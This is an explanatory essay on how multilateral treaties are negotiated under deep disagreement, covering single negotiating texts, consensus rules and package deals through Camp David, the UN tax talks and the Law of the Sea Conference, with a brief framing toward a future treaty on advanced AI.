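# How Multilateral Treaties Are Negotiated under Deep Disagreement: Single Texts, Consensus and Package Deals, with Their Application to Advanced AI

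## How a multilateral treaty text is drafted, negotiated and adopted

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement that binds three or more states under international law. Governments have used such treaties to settle rights over the oceans, ban chemical weapons and set the terms of world trade. When governments began in deep disagreement, negotiators often worked from one shared draft, decided by consensus instead of by vote, and combined many issues into a single bargain. Negotiators of a treaty on advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their more capable successors, including possible superintelligence) would probably use the same methods, because they would also face deep disagreement.

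That difficulty comes partly from the number of participants. Friedheim (1976), in *Parliamentary Diplomacy*, counted over 150 states that could usually claim a seat at United Nations conferences. At the 1974 Caracas session of the Law of the Sea Conference, about 1,450 people held credentials from their governments, and journalists estimated total attendance, including press and observers, at about 5,000. According to the United Nations' *Conference Diplomacy* (2014), the conference also began with a long list of connected issues and many proposals and variants from a preparatory committee, and states then submitted more.

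A national parliament can settle a disagreement by voting. An international conference can vote too, but the result does not bind the states that lose, because no rule binds a sovereign state without its consent. Friedheim observed that by the 1970s developing countries could outvote everyone else, yet they mostly used their numbers on symbolic questions or on matters that powerful states did not much care about. They held back on issues that mattered to powerful states because they could not enforce the result and might drive those states out of the process. He offered this as a working hypothesis and warned against reading it as a law. Because a vote cannot bind the losers, negotiators have to find wording that states with opposed aims can all accept. The legal theorist Philip Allott, quoted by the legal scholar Samantha Besson, called this "finding a third thing which neither party wants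 but both parties can accept".

### From mandate to entry into force

A negotiation starts with a mandate, usually a resolution of the UN General Assembly that fixes the objective and who may take part. Agreeing on the mandate can take years, as it did for the UN's current talks on tax. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025), Nigeria put forward a first resolution for the African states in December 2022. A report by the Secretary-General followed in September 2023, and a committee met three times in 2024 to write terms of reference before the Assembly set up a negotiating committee, which is to deliver a framework convention and two protocols (more specific treaties attached to it) by 2027. States continue to invoke the mandate once they are negotiating the text. When the committee took up the draft convention's opening articles in August 2026,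 the African states defended the wording by arguing that it matched the terms of reference, according to Tax Justice Network Africa's *Updates from the Fifth Session of the historic Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2026).

Negotiators next turn to the rules of procedure. According to the *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook* (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues, 2024), the rule on voting majorities is among the most divisive items in most environmental negotiations, and some bodies never settle it. The parties to the UN conventions on climate change and on biodiversity have always worked under draft rules that omit the voting rule. Adopting rules of procedure requires consensus, and without a voting rule, so does every decision of substance. A few parties can therefore keep the consensus requirement in place indefinitely by refusing to agree on a voting rule.

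Then someone has to write a first draft. For the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, negotiators asked the secretariat (the permanent staff who service the talks) for a basic text. For the Biosafety Protocol, which covers the movement of living modified organisms across borders, the secretariat drafted the easier provisions and states submitted their own versions of the hard ones. The chair turned these into a negotiating text, which Kulovesi and colleagues describe as very cluttered. The first two conferences on the law of the sea worked from a draft by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. For the third, Buzan (1981) explains in *Negotiating by Consensus*, states did the drafting themselves because the struggle over the oceans had become so political.

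Delegates do most of the bargaining outside the plenary hall. The plenary sends hard items to working groups or contact groups, which any state can join. If these stall, the chair may gather a small group of "Friends of the Chair", chosen to represent the regions and the loudest opponents. Small groups draft faster, but the states left out may refuse what they produce. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the Copenhagen Accord was written by a group of mostly heads of state and government that included representatives of every regional group. Several countries still challenged the Accord in the closing plenary because the parties had never approved the procedure, and the conference "took note" of the Accord instead of adopting it.

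Adoption fixes the text but does not bind any state to it. States may then sign, and a signature normally obliges a state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty (or performs an equivalent act such as acceptance or accession), after whatever procedure its own law requires, often a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have taken that step. The biodiversity convention needed 30 ratifications, and the Minamata Convention on mercury needed 50. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed at least 55 parties that together accounted for an estimated 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

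### One article in three forms

Drafts go by several names, and an invented example is the easiest way to keep them apart. Suppose that states are negotiating a treaty on rocket launches, and that Article 7 will deal with warnings about falling debris. A country that lies under the flight paths proposes:

> Each Party shall notify all other Parties at least 30 days before any launch whose debris may fall outside its territory, and shall supply a technical description of the rocket.

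A country that launches many rockets proposes something weaker:

> Each Party should, where it considers this appropriate, notify the Secretariat as soon as practicable before any launch whose debris may fall outside its territory.

The chair can print the two side by side. Salpin, Kreilhuber and Mrema (2007), in *Glossary of Terms for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, call such a document a chair's compilation, and it brings nobody any closer. The usual next step is to merge the proposals into one article and put square brackets around the words on which there is no agreement:

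> Each Party [shall] [should, where it considers this appropriate,] notify [all other Parties] [the Secretariat] [at least 30 days] [as soon as practicable] before any launch whose debris may fall outside its territory[, and shall supply a technical description of the rocket].

Delegates can now see that they agree on which launches the article covers and that four choices remain open, which makes sixteen possible articles. A draft that they revise session after session, deleting brackets as they settle points and adding them as new doubts come up, is called a rolling text. It records provisional agreement and remaining disagreement. Brackets may also surround words that nobody has discussed yet, so a heavily bracketed page does not always mean a bitter dispute. Real drafts are more complicated than the rocket article. In the November 1998 draft of the Biosafety Protocol, the brackets in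 one clause left open whether the importing or the exporting state would act, and whether it "may" or "shall" do so.

At some point the chair may lose patience, or the delegates may ask for help, and the chair writes this:

> Each Party shall notify the Secretariat at least 10 days before any launch whose debris may fall outside its territory. The Secretariat shall inform all other Parties without delay. A Party may withhold technical details that it considers sensitive for its security.

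"Shall" comes from the first proposal and the Secretariat from the second. The ten days and the last sentence are new. This is a chair's text, a draft in which the presiding officer chooses among the parties' proposals or replaces them. A chair can make large changes. On the fifth day of what should have been the last session on the Biosafety Protocol, the chair introduced a text with some key provisions that differed significantly from those in the draft delegates had prepared for.

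If the whole treaty takes this form, with one version of every article, the conference has a single negotiating text. Buzan stresses that such a text has no status and commits no one. It gives states a common basis for bargaining and draws them away from their separate starting positions, and to do this it has to reflect the main trends of opinion. He also expected it to have a substantial influence on any final agreement, so whoever drafts it has real power. A draft can be both a single negotiating text and a chair's text, since the first term describes its form and the second describes who wrote it. But a secretariat could also write a single negotiating text, and a chair's text may cover just one difficult article. Delegates can add brackets to either kind of text again when they negotiate over it.

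### What counts as consensus

Consensus means that a body adopts a decision without a vote because no participant formally objects. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention defines it as "the absence of any formal objection", and under the World Trade Organization's rules on disputes, only objections from members present at the meeting count. In practice, the chair asks whether there is consensus and, if no state objects, declares "It is so decided."

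A government can therefore dislike a text and still be part of the consensus. Dipublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts that Japan set out its problems with the proposed amendments on aggression at the 2010 review conference of the International Criminal Court, then let them pass. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will (2009) observed delegations that joined a consensus on UN resolutions and then recorded their complaints, and some withdrew from the consensus altogether.

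Suppose that, of 100 states, 60 like a draft, 25 do not care and 15 dislike it. Under unanimity, which requires every state to say yes, the draft fails. Under a two-thirds rule it passes by 60 to 15 if the 25 abstain, since abstentions normally do not count. Under consensus it is adopted unless one of the 15 openly objects. Many conferences seek consensus but allow a vote as a last resort. The best-known case is the "gentleman's agreement" that preceded the Law of the Sea negotiations. Under this arrangement, the 15 know that the others can eventually outvote them, so they do better to bargain for changes than to hold out. Votes remain very rare even where the rules allow them, but Kulovesi and colleagues think that voting rules can still affect how a consensus develops.

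Under Article 9 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), adopting a treaty's text requires the consent of all the states that helped draw it up. At an international conference, though, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority decides to apply a different rule. If 120 states vote, 80 can adopt the text, or decide beforehand that the conference will adopt it only by consensus. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus.

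A single objection may not always block a consensus, despite what the definition suggests. Kulovesi and colleagues advise a state that wants to block to raise its flag, object clearly, and object again if the meeting goes ahead regardless. Bolivia objected expressly at the Cancún climate conference in 2010, but the president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, overruled it and declared consensus to loud applause. Other chairs have brought down the gavel quickly, as Jean Ripert did to adopt the UN climate convention itself while oil-exporting states and Malaysia were still asking to speak. These episodes are hard to defend if, as the jurist Marotta Rangel held, the validity of the whole process depends on how far the chair investigates whether there are objections. Dipublico adds that once some objections do not count, somebody has to decide how many, and whose. It is doubtful that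 a chair would overrule the United States or China as Espinosa overruled Bolivia.

Buzan distinguishes between passive and active consensus. Consensus is passive when the chair only has to confirm that nobody objects, typically because states more or less agree already. It is active when states start far apart and the chairs manage a search for agreement, through informal groups and successive drafts, until they have a text that no one will block. The rule of procedure can be the same in both cases, but active consensus takes far more time and skill. Negotiators are also tempted to settle for vague wording. Kulovesi and colleagues warn against the "constructive ambiguity" of the last hours, when each side accepts wording that it can read its own way. One of Buzan's examples is "peaceful purposes", which the drafters of the 1970 declaration of principles for the seabed left undefined.

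### Package deals

In a package deal, states exchange concessions on some issues for gains on others, and they accept or reject all the parts together. In the rocket treaty, the launching country might accept "shall" in Article 7 because Article 12 caps what it must pay for damage. The country under the flight path might accept the cap because Article 7 requires the warnings it wants, and neither country would make its concession without the other's.

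Negotiators protect such trades with the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. If delegates clear the last brackets from Article 7 in the second year of talks, their agreement is still conditional, and the launching country may take back its "shall" if Article 12 collapses in the fourth year. The rule makes it safer to concede early, but it also means that a dispute over one remaining article can hold up dozens of finished ones.

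Chairs often assemble the packages themselves. The draft that became the basis of the Paris Agreement contained proposals that linked two or more topics, and Kulovesi and colleagues advise delegates not to alter such proposals unless important national interests are at stake. A state could still undo part of a package at the end by making a reservation, a unilateral statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. Most environmental treaties forbid reservations. The usual explanation is that all parties should apply the same rules, but the ban also stops a government from keeping its gains while dropping the concessions it made in return.

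### Adoption without the states that matter

A conference can follow every step correctly and still adopt a text that the most important states ignore. The tax negotiations run this risk. On the first day of the February 2025 session, the United States delegation announced that it would reject the outcome and walked out. The remaining states spent most of the week debating the decision rule. Five European countries proposed that the committee decide only by consensus, but their motion lost by 98 votes to 42, with 10 abstentions.

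The committee then adopted the chair's compromise, which requires it to exhaust every effort to reach consensus before it votes. In a vote, the convention itself needs a simple majority and protocols need two-thirds, according to Eurodad's *An important step forward for UN Tax Convention negotiations*. Nobody objected to the compromise, so it passed by consensus, but ICTD's *A decision on decision making and no disputes on dispute resolution* reports that delegates from both sides said they were unhappy with it. Japan immediately disassociated itself from the decision and said it would reconsider whether to keep taking part.

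Both sides had reasonable concerns. Kenya and others feared that a strict consensus rule would let a few governments stall the talks and preserve the present tax system. Singapore replied that few countries would take up tax rules passed by a simple majority. The developing countries have enough votes to adopt a convention, but they cannot make the United States, home to many of the largest multinational companies, apply it. IISD, the institute that publishes the Bulletin, reported after the November 2025 session that the United States was still not taking part. The committee published a draft convention before its February 2026 session and aims to finish in 2027, Regfollower reports.

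Negotiators can keep a treaty from taking effect without the states that matter most by making its entry into force depend on enough of them joining. The Paris Agreement did this by requiring, among other conditions, that its parties account for at least 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions. Such a threshold keeps early joiners from bearing the treaty's burdens alone, but it also means that the largest states can block the treaty for everyone if enough of them stay out.

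## Why one draft and linked issues can produce agreement: Camp David and bargaining theory

A government compares any proposed treaty with its no-agreement alternative, meaning what it can expect if the talks fail. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every necessary party prefers to its own alternative. If that zone is empty, no drafting technique will help. Talks often fail even when the zone is not empty, because governments hide what they would accept and fear that any concession will become the starting point for the next demand. Working from one draft helps them find a deal in the zone. Linking issues can widen the zone or create one where none existed.

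### Fisher's one-text method

In ordinary bargaining, each side opens with an extreme position and makes concessions until they agree. Roger Fisher, a law professor at Harvard, promoted a procedure in which both sides instead work on a draft that neither of them wrote.

A mediator begins by asking each side what it needs and why. In the rocket treaty, the country under the flight path may want 30 days' notice so that it can clear fishing boats from the area, though clearing them takes only ten. The launching country may resist mainly because it wants to protect technical secrets. The mediator writes a text that tries to meet both concerns, says it is only a draft, and asks each side what is wrong with it. Neither side has to accept anything. Offering to take 20 days instead of 30 would be a concession, but a delegate who says that five days are too few to clear the boats is only giving the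 mediator information. The mediator revises the draft, asks for more criticism, and repeats this until no further improvement seems possible. The mediator then asks each side to accept or reject the whole text.

Wagner (1991), in *Processes for Impasse Resolution*, recommends using the single-text method early, before the sides have committed to their own proposals, or to break a stalemate. The drawbacks she lists are that the parties may fix on details too soon, the mediator has to guess how much the draft should cover, and the process usually needs some ultimatum to end it. A bare yes-or-no question also makes agreeing and refusing equally easy.

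Wagner credits the method to Louis Sohn, a Harvard colleague of Fisher's who had spent years in the Law of the Sea negotiations. William Ury tells the story in *In Memoriam*, a set of tributes (Bordone and others, 2013). In early September 1978, Fisher played tennis with Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, who was preparing a summit between Egypt and Israel. Fisher asked his colleagues for ideas, Sohn described the single negotiating text, and Fisher and Ury, then a graduate student working for him, wrote it up for Vance. If Ury has the month right, Vance had their memo for a few days at most before the summit opened. The Law of the Sea Conference did not finish until 1982, so the technique had not yet produced a treaty there when Sohn recommended it.

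### Thirteen days and two texts

President Jimmy Carter welcomed Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, on 5 September 1978. Egypt and Israel had fought a war five years earlier, and Israel still occupied the Sinai peninsula, which it had captured from Egypt in 1967.

Carter told Sadat on the first day of the summit that he would hold back any American proposal until Sadat and Begin had explored their differences, according to the State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, an annotated chronology. Sadat presented an Egyptian paper the next day. Begin complained that it "smacks of a victorious state dictating peace to the defeated" and wanted Sadat to withdraw it. After three bitter meetings in two days, Sadat declared a stalemate, and the chronology lists no further negotiating session with all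 three leaders.

The American draft appeared on the sixth day. Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, had written it as though the talks had already succeeded. His *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State* says that Sadat and Begin "have agreed" on a framework at a meeting that began on September 5, and it leaves the end date blank. The Americans showed the draft to the Israelis first and argued over it with them until three in the morning. They marked on a master copy which Israeli changes they accepted, and Carter took the revised version to Sadat later that day. The Egyptian delegation thought it retreated from earlier American positions and sent back written comments. On September 13 Carter worked on the text for almost eleven hours with one drafter from each side, Aharon Barak for Israel and Osama el-Baz for Egypt.

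By then there was a second text, containing terms for the Sinai that Carter had sketched on a yellow pad in about half an hour on 12 September. He took this one to Sadat first, and Sadat asked for only two changes. Wagner repeats the usual count of twenty-three drafts in thirteen days. The thirteen days include both the first and the last, but the number of drafts is less certain. William Quandt, a member of the American team, recalls in The Cairo Review's *Reflections on Camp David at 40* that the broad framework alone went through some twenty versions, while Carter spent most of his time on the Egyptian–Israeli text.

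The talks nearly collapsed on 15 September, when Sadat told Vance that he was going home. He explained that if he signed an agreement with Carter and Begin did not, the agreement would become the basis for further compromises in any later negotiation. Sadat saw that the other side could treat his acceptance of a draft as a new starting point, even though a draft formally commits nobody. Carter persuaded him to stay until Sunday and had Quandt prepare a speech announcing that the talks had failed.

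The hardest question about the Sinai was whether Israel would remove its settlements there. Begin had said that his right eye would fall out before he agreed to dismantle a single one, and Sadat would compromise on the timing of withdrawal but not on the principle. The negotiators resolved this by having Begin agree to let the Knesset, Israel's parliament, vote on the settlements. Quandt writes that Begin knew it would give them up if peace required it. The leaders signed two framework documents at the White House on the night of 17 September, and the peace treaty took another six months.

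The two documents are useful to compare because the same people negotiated them in the same fortnight under the same procedure. There was a zone of possible agreement for the Sinai, where the leaders settled terms that they could turn into a treaty, but probably none for the West Bank. In the West Bank negotiations, Egypt wanted the text to mention Palestinian self-determination and Israel's duty to withdraw, and Begin refused both. After some twenty drafts, the negotiators had what Quandt calls "virtually incomprehensible language" that disguised the disagreement. He now thinks the Americans should have dropped the broad framework and kept only a general commitment to a wider peace in the preamble.

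### What American power added

Some of the success came from American incentives and had little to do with drafting. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Two Weeks at Camp David*, Sadat had lost Soviet support and needed a new source of economic and military aid, and he had to make peace with Israel to become an American client. On 15 September the American team told the Israelis that the United States was ready to provide equipment for their security. The next day Carter went over with Sadat everything he would gain from success and lose from failure.

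These offers and warnings changed what each side would face without an agreement. Fisher's method searches the zone of possible agreement, whereas Carter could also enlarge it. *Camp David* (Princen, 1991) argues that Carter wanted the advantages of a facilitator, but that being president constrained him to play power politics as usual. Lawrence Wright, in The Cairo Review (2019), gives the method more credit. He argues that Carter's control of the single text let him lock in gains and gradually reduce the points of disagreement. Wright also thinks that no other potential mediator was as powerful and impartial as the United States. Sadat may not have wanted impartiality, though. *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation* (Zartman, 2008) notes that Sadat had banked on a "biased" mediator to improve Egypt's fortunes.

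One case is not enough to separate these causes. The single draft probably let Sadat and Begin bargain when they could no longer usefully meet, and American aid and commitments probably made the result worth signing. A conference chair who uses the same method cannot offer military equipment. Even with American leverage, Israeli and Palestinian leaders failed to agree at a second Camp David summit in 2000. Rosenberg (2012) attributes that failure to the absence of any zone of possible agreement. That may be right, but the failure alone does not prove it, because parties can also miss a deal that both would have preferred to no agreement.

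### How a mediator searches for joint gains

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, turned the one-text method into a model. The mediator proposes a complete but deliberately poor package, then a series of new ones, each of which both parties prefer to the one before. Each change is a joint gain, meaning that it makes at least one party better off and neither worse off. The process should stop at a Pareto optimal package, where no further joint gain is possible.

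Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen (1999), in *How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model*, worked out a procedure of this kind for two parties, and Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations*, extended the approach to any number. They treat a draft as a point x in a space with one dimension for each issue. Party i's satisfaction with the draft is its utility, uᵢ(x). The mediator looks for a direction d in which a small step raises every party's utility:

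> ∇uᵢ(x) · d > 0 for every party i

The mediator moves the draft in that direction for as long as everyone gains, then looks for a new direction, and stops when there is none. The parties never have to reveal their full preferences, because the mediator only asks them to make simple comparisons. *Method of Improving Directions* (Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen, 2002) gives the example "which of these two alternatives do you prefer, A or B?"

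For example, suppose a treaty covers two issues. Party A's ideal treaty is the point (0,0) and party B's is (10,0), so they disagree only on the first issue. Each party prefers drafts closer to its ideal. If the mediator's first draft is (5,6), lowering the second number brings it closer to both ideals, so both parties approve every step down to (5,0). The search ends there because any move closer to A's ideal is a move away from B's.

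| First draft | Final draft | A's distance from its ideal | B's distance from its ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,6) | (5,0) | falls from 7.8 to 5 | falls from 7.8 to 5 |
| (2,6) | (2,0) | falls from 6.3 to 2 | falls from 10 to 8 |

If the first draft is (2,6), the same procedure leads to (2,0). Both parties again gain at every step and the result is again Pareto optimal, but A now has most of what it wanted. If the talks had begun at (5,6), B would have rejected (2,0), which is slightly worse for B than that first draft. A drafter can therefore favour one side without proposing any change that hurts the other.

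The first draft does not fully determine the outcome, however. From (2,6) the mediator could also move the draft sideways on its way down, and any end point between (0,0) and about (6.3,0) would leave both parties better off than at (2,6). B can also reject the final draft. If B can do as well without a treaty as it would at a distance of 7 from its ideal, it will refuse (2,0), and the mediator will have to find a point closer to B's ideal.

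### An experiment with biased first drafts

Raiffa suspected that the starting draft would influence the final agreement. Korhonen, Oretskin and colleagues tested this with students in Helsinki and Las Cruces, New Mexico (*The Impact of a Biased Starting Position in a Single Negotiation Text*, 1995).

In Helsinki, 20 pairs of students bargained as labour and management over wages, vacation, job security and fringe benefits. Each issue had five possible levels, which made 625 packages, and each student had a private table of the points each level was worth. The experimenters gave each pair four drafts in turn. Each draft was better for both sides than the one before, and the fourth was Pareto optimal. The pairs could accept the fourth draft or go on bargaining by themselves. Some pairs received drafts that favoured one side throughout, others received drafts that started out biased but became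 even by the fourth, and a third group received even drafts throughout.

Eight pairs received drafts that stayed biased, and seven of them reached agreements that favoured the same side as the drafts. When the fourth draft favoured labour, it gave labour 124 points and management 64, and the four pairs who received it settled on average at about 107 for labour and 87 for management. When it favoured management by 126 to 62, the average settlement was about 111 for management and 90 for labour. In both cases the students removed around two-thirds of the bias. When later drafts had corrected the bias, the researchers found no effect of the early bias on the outcome. The last draft therefore seems to have mattered more than the first, and a biased first draft does harm mainly when the bias is left uncorrected.

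The 21 pairs in Las Cruces negotiated the terms of a temporary job in Europe, judging them by their own preferences instead of a table of points. Of the 15 pairs who received biased drafts, 14 settled in the direction of the bias. In these 15 pairs, 21 of the 30 students correctly said which side the last draft favoured. But noticing the bias was little use to them, because 10 of the 12 students who received even drafts also thought the draft was biased.

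Korhonen and colleagues suggest that the students deferred to the mediator's authority. They also point out that once a draft is Pareto optimal, any correction takes something from the party the draft favours, and that party has little reason to agree. Both explanations could apply to a conference chair. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from 41 pairs of business students bargaining mainly for course credit. The Helsinki experimenters also prepared their drafts in advance, so nobody revised a draft in response to a party's criticism, which is the step of Fisher's method that is supposed to expose bias.

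The same researchers compared ten ways of producing a neutral first draft, such as tossing a coin over each issue or taking the midpoint on each. One of the more promising is to settle half the issues in each side's favour, choosing ones that side cares about less. Both sides will dislike the result about equally, and they can improve it by obvious trades.

### The arithmetic of linked issues

Vo and Padgham (2007), in *Searching for Joint Gains in Automated Negotiations*, name several sources of joint gain. One is an issue on which the parties are not really opposed, like the second issue in the example above. Another is a pair of issues that the parties value differently, which makes package deals possible.

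Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett (1979), in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations*, explained why linking issues can help governments agree. An agreement may produce more gains than losses overall and still fail because the gains go to one side. The winner could pay the loser, but governments are often unwilling to pay each other openly. Linking the agreement to a second one that favors the other side can replace the payment.

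Suppose that issue X is worth +5 to A and −3 to B, and that issue Y is worth −2 to A and +6 to B. B refuses a treaty on X and A refuses a treaty on Y, but a treaty on both gives each of them +3. At the Law of the Sea Conference, governments likewise traded navigation rights for rules on seabed mining. If a third party, C, loses 1 on each issue and the conference needs its consent, the package of X and Y fails until somebody adds an issue on which C gains more than 2.

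| Issue | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +5 | −3 | −1 |
| Y | −2 | +6 | −1 |
| X and Y together | +3 | +3 | −2 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| X, Y and Z together | +2 | +2 | +1 |

In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) warned that adding issues or parties can also shrink or destroy a zone of possible agreement. Suppose that A insists on adding issue W, worth +6 to A, −3 to B and nothing to C. The package's total value rises from 5 to 8, but B's share falls to −1, so B rejects the package. Or suppose instead that a fourth country joins and loses 2 on each of the three original issues. It needs more than 6 in compensation, but the other three can offer at most 5, their combined gain.

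Adding parties can also make a deal possible. In an example from Sebenius, a cautious owner wants to sell a risky business to a buyer who is even more cautious. Suppose the business is worth 100 on average, the owner would accept 90 to be rid of the risk, and the buyer would pay only 80. If the buyer brings in three equally cautious partners, each bears a quarter of the risk, and in Sebenius's model the four together would pay 95.

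The American team at Camp David faced this problem. Sadat wanted to tie peace between Egypt and Israel to something for the Palestinians, so that other Arabs could not accuse him of making a separate peace, but Begin wanted the treaty to stand by itself. Before the summit, Quandt and his colleagues advised Carter that one of his biggest challenges would be finding a balance between too much linkage and too little. The final documents linked the two subjects only loosely, which was about as much as Begin would accept.

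The decision rule affects how the parties divide the gains. If two votes out of three were enough, A and B would adopt X and Y and gain 3 each, and C would lose 2 (assuming that C suffers the effects whether or not it joins). If the conference needs consensus, A and B have to include Z, and C can ask for more than Z's original terms. A version of Z that reduces A's and B's gains by 2.5 each and gives C 6 would leave A and B with only 0.5 each and C with 4, but A and B would still do better to accept it than to have no deal. C's threat to block is risky, since C also gets nothing if the talks fail, and it works only if A and B believe it. But each country that must consent can make the same threat, and if two of them each demand most of the gains, there is no deal.

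### Honest answers, known preferences and kept promises

The algorithm works only if the parties answer the mediator honestly. In the two-issue example, B could reject every step straight down from (5,6) and approve only steps that also moved the draft towards its own ideal. The draft might then end at (7,0) instead of (5,0). A would still be slightly better off than under the first draft and might never learn that B had been bluffing. Korhonen and colleagues rated their own computer method for choosing a first draft poorly on this point, because it depends on what the parties tell the mediator.

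The parties also have to know what they want. Some of the Las Cruces results suggested that the students had either misunderstood the questions about their preferences or changed their minds during the bargaining. A government's preferences are harder to establish than a student's, because its ministries and parliament may disagree. Sebenius accepts the usual caveats about treating each party as a single rational actor. At Camp David, Begin's colleagues told Carter that on some issues Begin might disapprove but let the Knesset decide. Sebenius also notes that large packages make preferences harder to establish, since each added issue requires more information and may affect the others in unforeseen ways.

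Finally, both parties get the gains in the table only if both keep their promises. Carter left Camp David believing that Begin had promised to freeze settlements on the West Bank for about a year, and he had told Sadat so, but the freeze in Begin's letter was for three months. At a reunion of the participants 25 years later, described in the Center for Israel Education's *The Wilson Center Camp David 25th Anniversary Forum*, Carter and Israel's former attorney general still disagreed about what Begin had promised. A party may also break a clear promise. If A collects its gain on X and then abandons its concession on Y, it keeps +5 instead of +3, and B is left with −3. Sadat guarded against this in the Sinai agreement by insisting that full diplomatic relations would begin only when Israel had completed its interim withdrawal.

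## The Law of the Sea Conference, 1973 to 1982

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea wrote one treaty for almost every use of the ocean, including fishing, shipping, naval passage, research and mining. It opened in New York in December 1973 and adopted the treaty on 30 April 1982, using a single text, consensus and a package deal to reach agreement. Most of the treaty has lasted, but a second agreement rewrote the part on seabed mining in 1994 because most industrial countries had stayed out. The United States has still not joined.

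### No draft and one agenda

In the 1960s governments could not agree how far a country's rights extended from its shore. Conferences in 1958 and 1960 had failed to fix the width of the territorial sea, the coastal belt in which a state is almost fully sovereign. Britain and Iceland, both members of NATO, confronted each other over fishing. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, asked who should control the deep ocean floor, which lay outside every country's jurisdiction. Mining companies were interested in the seabed's manganese nodules, lumps of mineral that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1970 the General Assembly declared the deep seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind, but it did not settle who could mine them or on what terms.

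The great powers wanted a short agenda. Alan Beesley, Canada's ambassador to the conference and chair of its drafting committee, recalls in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* (1983) that the Soviet Union proposed a twelve-mile territorial sea with a corridor of free passage. The United States soon joined the proposal, which came to include fisheries. He writes that developing countries, along with Canada and Norway, thought none of the main issues could be settled unless all of them were. These countries probably also had a tactical reason for wanting a longer agenda. The naval powers wanted free passage above all, and a conference about passage alone would have left everyone else with little to ask for in return.

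They also insisted on a single treaty. The 1958 conference had produced separate conventions, and Canada had ratified only the one it liked, on the continental shelf (the seabed that extends from a country's coast). Beesley admits this and says the negotiators at the new conference wanted to stop states from picking and choosing again.

The political stakes had already ruled out asking the UN's legal experts for a preparatory draft, and the wide agenda made one harder to write. The General Assembly gave the drafting to its Seabed Committee. In *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*, a United Nations lecture outline, the Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh complains that this committee had 91 members and, worse, that its meetings were open to others. The committee produced volumes of rival proposals, so the conference began with 25 agenda items and no common text on any of them.

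### The gentleman's agreement

On 16 November 1973, a few weeks before the conference opened, the General Assembly approved what delegates called the gentleman's agreement. Under it, the conference was to make every effort to agree on matters of substance by consensus, and was not to vote on them until it had exhausted those efforts. It did not specify who would decide that the efforts were exhausted, or how.

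Delegates spent much of the first session electing officers and failed to agree on the rules of procedure. According to the record of the last day, the United Nations' *13th plenary meeting* (1973), the American delegate regretted that the conference seemed resigned to settling its procedure by a vote. Kenya's delegate replied that the gentleman's agreement did not require unanimity on every point. The conference's president, Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, proposed more consultations and a deadline of 27 June 1974, after which the conference would vote on its rules if necessary. He argued that the deadline would push delegates towards consensus.

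The rules the delegates adopted at the next session, in Caracas, made voting possible but slow. When a matter of substance first came up for a vote, the president could postpone it for a cooling-off period to look for an agreement. The conference then had to decide that it had exhausted all efforts to reach one. According to the United Nations (2014), that decision needed the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, including a majority of all the states taking part in the session. If 150 states took part and 100 of them voted, for example, the motion would need 76 votes, a majority of the 150, even though 67 would be two-thirds of those voting. After the motion passed, delegates still had to have two days' notice before they voted on the matter itself.

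A large majority could therefore still win, but it first had to show that it had tried to bargain, and a minority of just over a third could prevent a vote. The conference took no vote on substance for eight years. The Final Act (United Nations, 1982), its official record, lists votes during that time only on procedure, appointments and invitations to observers. A 1978 vote kept Amerasinghe in office after he had left his country's delegation.

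### From trends to a treaty text

At Caracas in 1974, the committee on coastal and navigation rights produced a paper called "Main trends", which set out alternative versions of each provision. Its chairman, Andrés Aguilar of Venezuela, had also written a single text, but colleagues persuaded him that it was too early to show it. The political scientist Edward Miles, who attended the sessions and interviewed delegates, reports this in a footnote in *The structure and effects of the decision process in the Seabed Committee* (1977). The single text that the committee received a year later was reportedly not very different from Aguilar's, but delegates had since become afraid of failing.

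By then the delegates had spent six weeks in Geneva in what Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* calls deadlock. Amerasinghe first proposed regional negotiating groups, which the conference rejected. He then proposed that the chairs of the three main committees each write a single text on their committee's subjects. The delegates accepted this because the texts would bind nobody, and they went home in May 1975 with more than 300 draft articles. Amerasinghe added a part on settling disputes.

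| Date | Text | Who chose the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | "Main trends" paper | Nobody: it listed alternatives |
| May 1975 | Informal Single Negotiating Text | Each committee chair, for that committee's subjects |
| May 1976 | Revised Single Negotiating Text | Each committee chair again (Aguilar had replaced the chair who wrote his committee's 1975 text), after delegates had discussed the first text |
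| July 1977 | Informal Composite Negotiating Text | The president and the chairs together, but each chair had the last word on his own part |
| 1979 and 1980 | Three revisions, the last called a draft convention | The conference's leaders as a group, under the 1978 rule described below |
| 1981 | Official draft convention | The same group, with the conference's approval |

An American official told Congress in 1975 that the first text was only a procedural device. That was true, but a group of American lawyers and academics who advised their government, Louis Sohn among them, expected it to become much more. Their report, *The Third United Nations Law of the Sea Conference* (1976), observed that such drafts tend to be presumed agreed unless somebody objects strongly. Delegates turn to fine points of wording, and major changes become harder with each revision.

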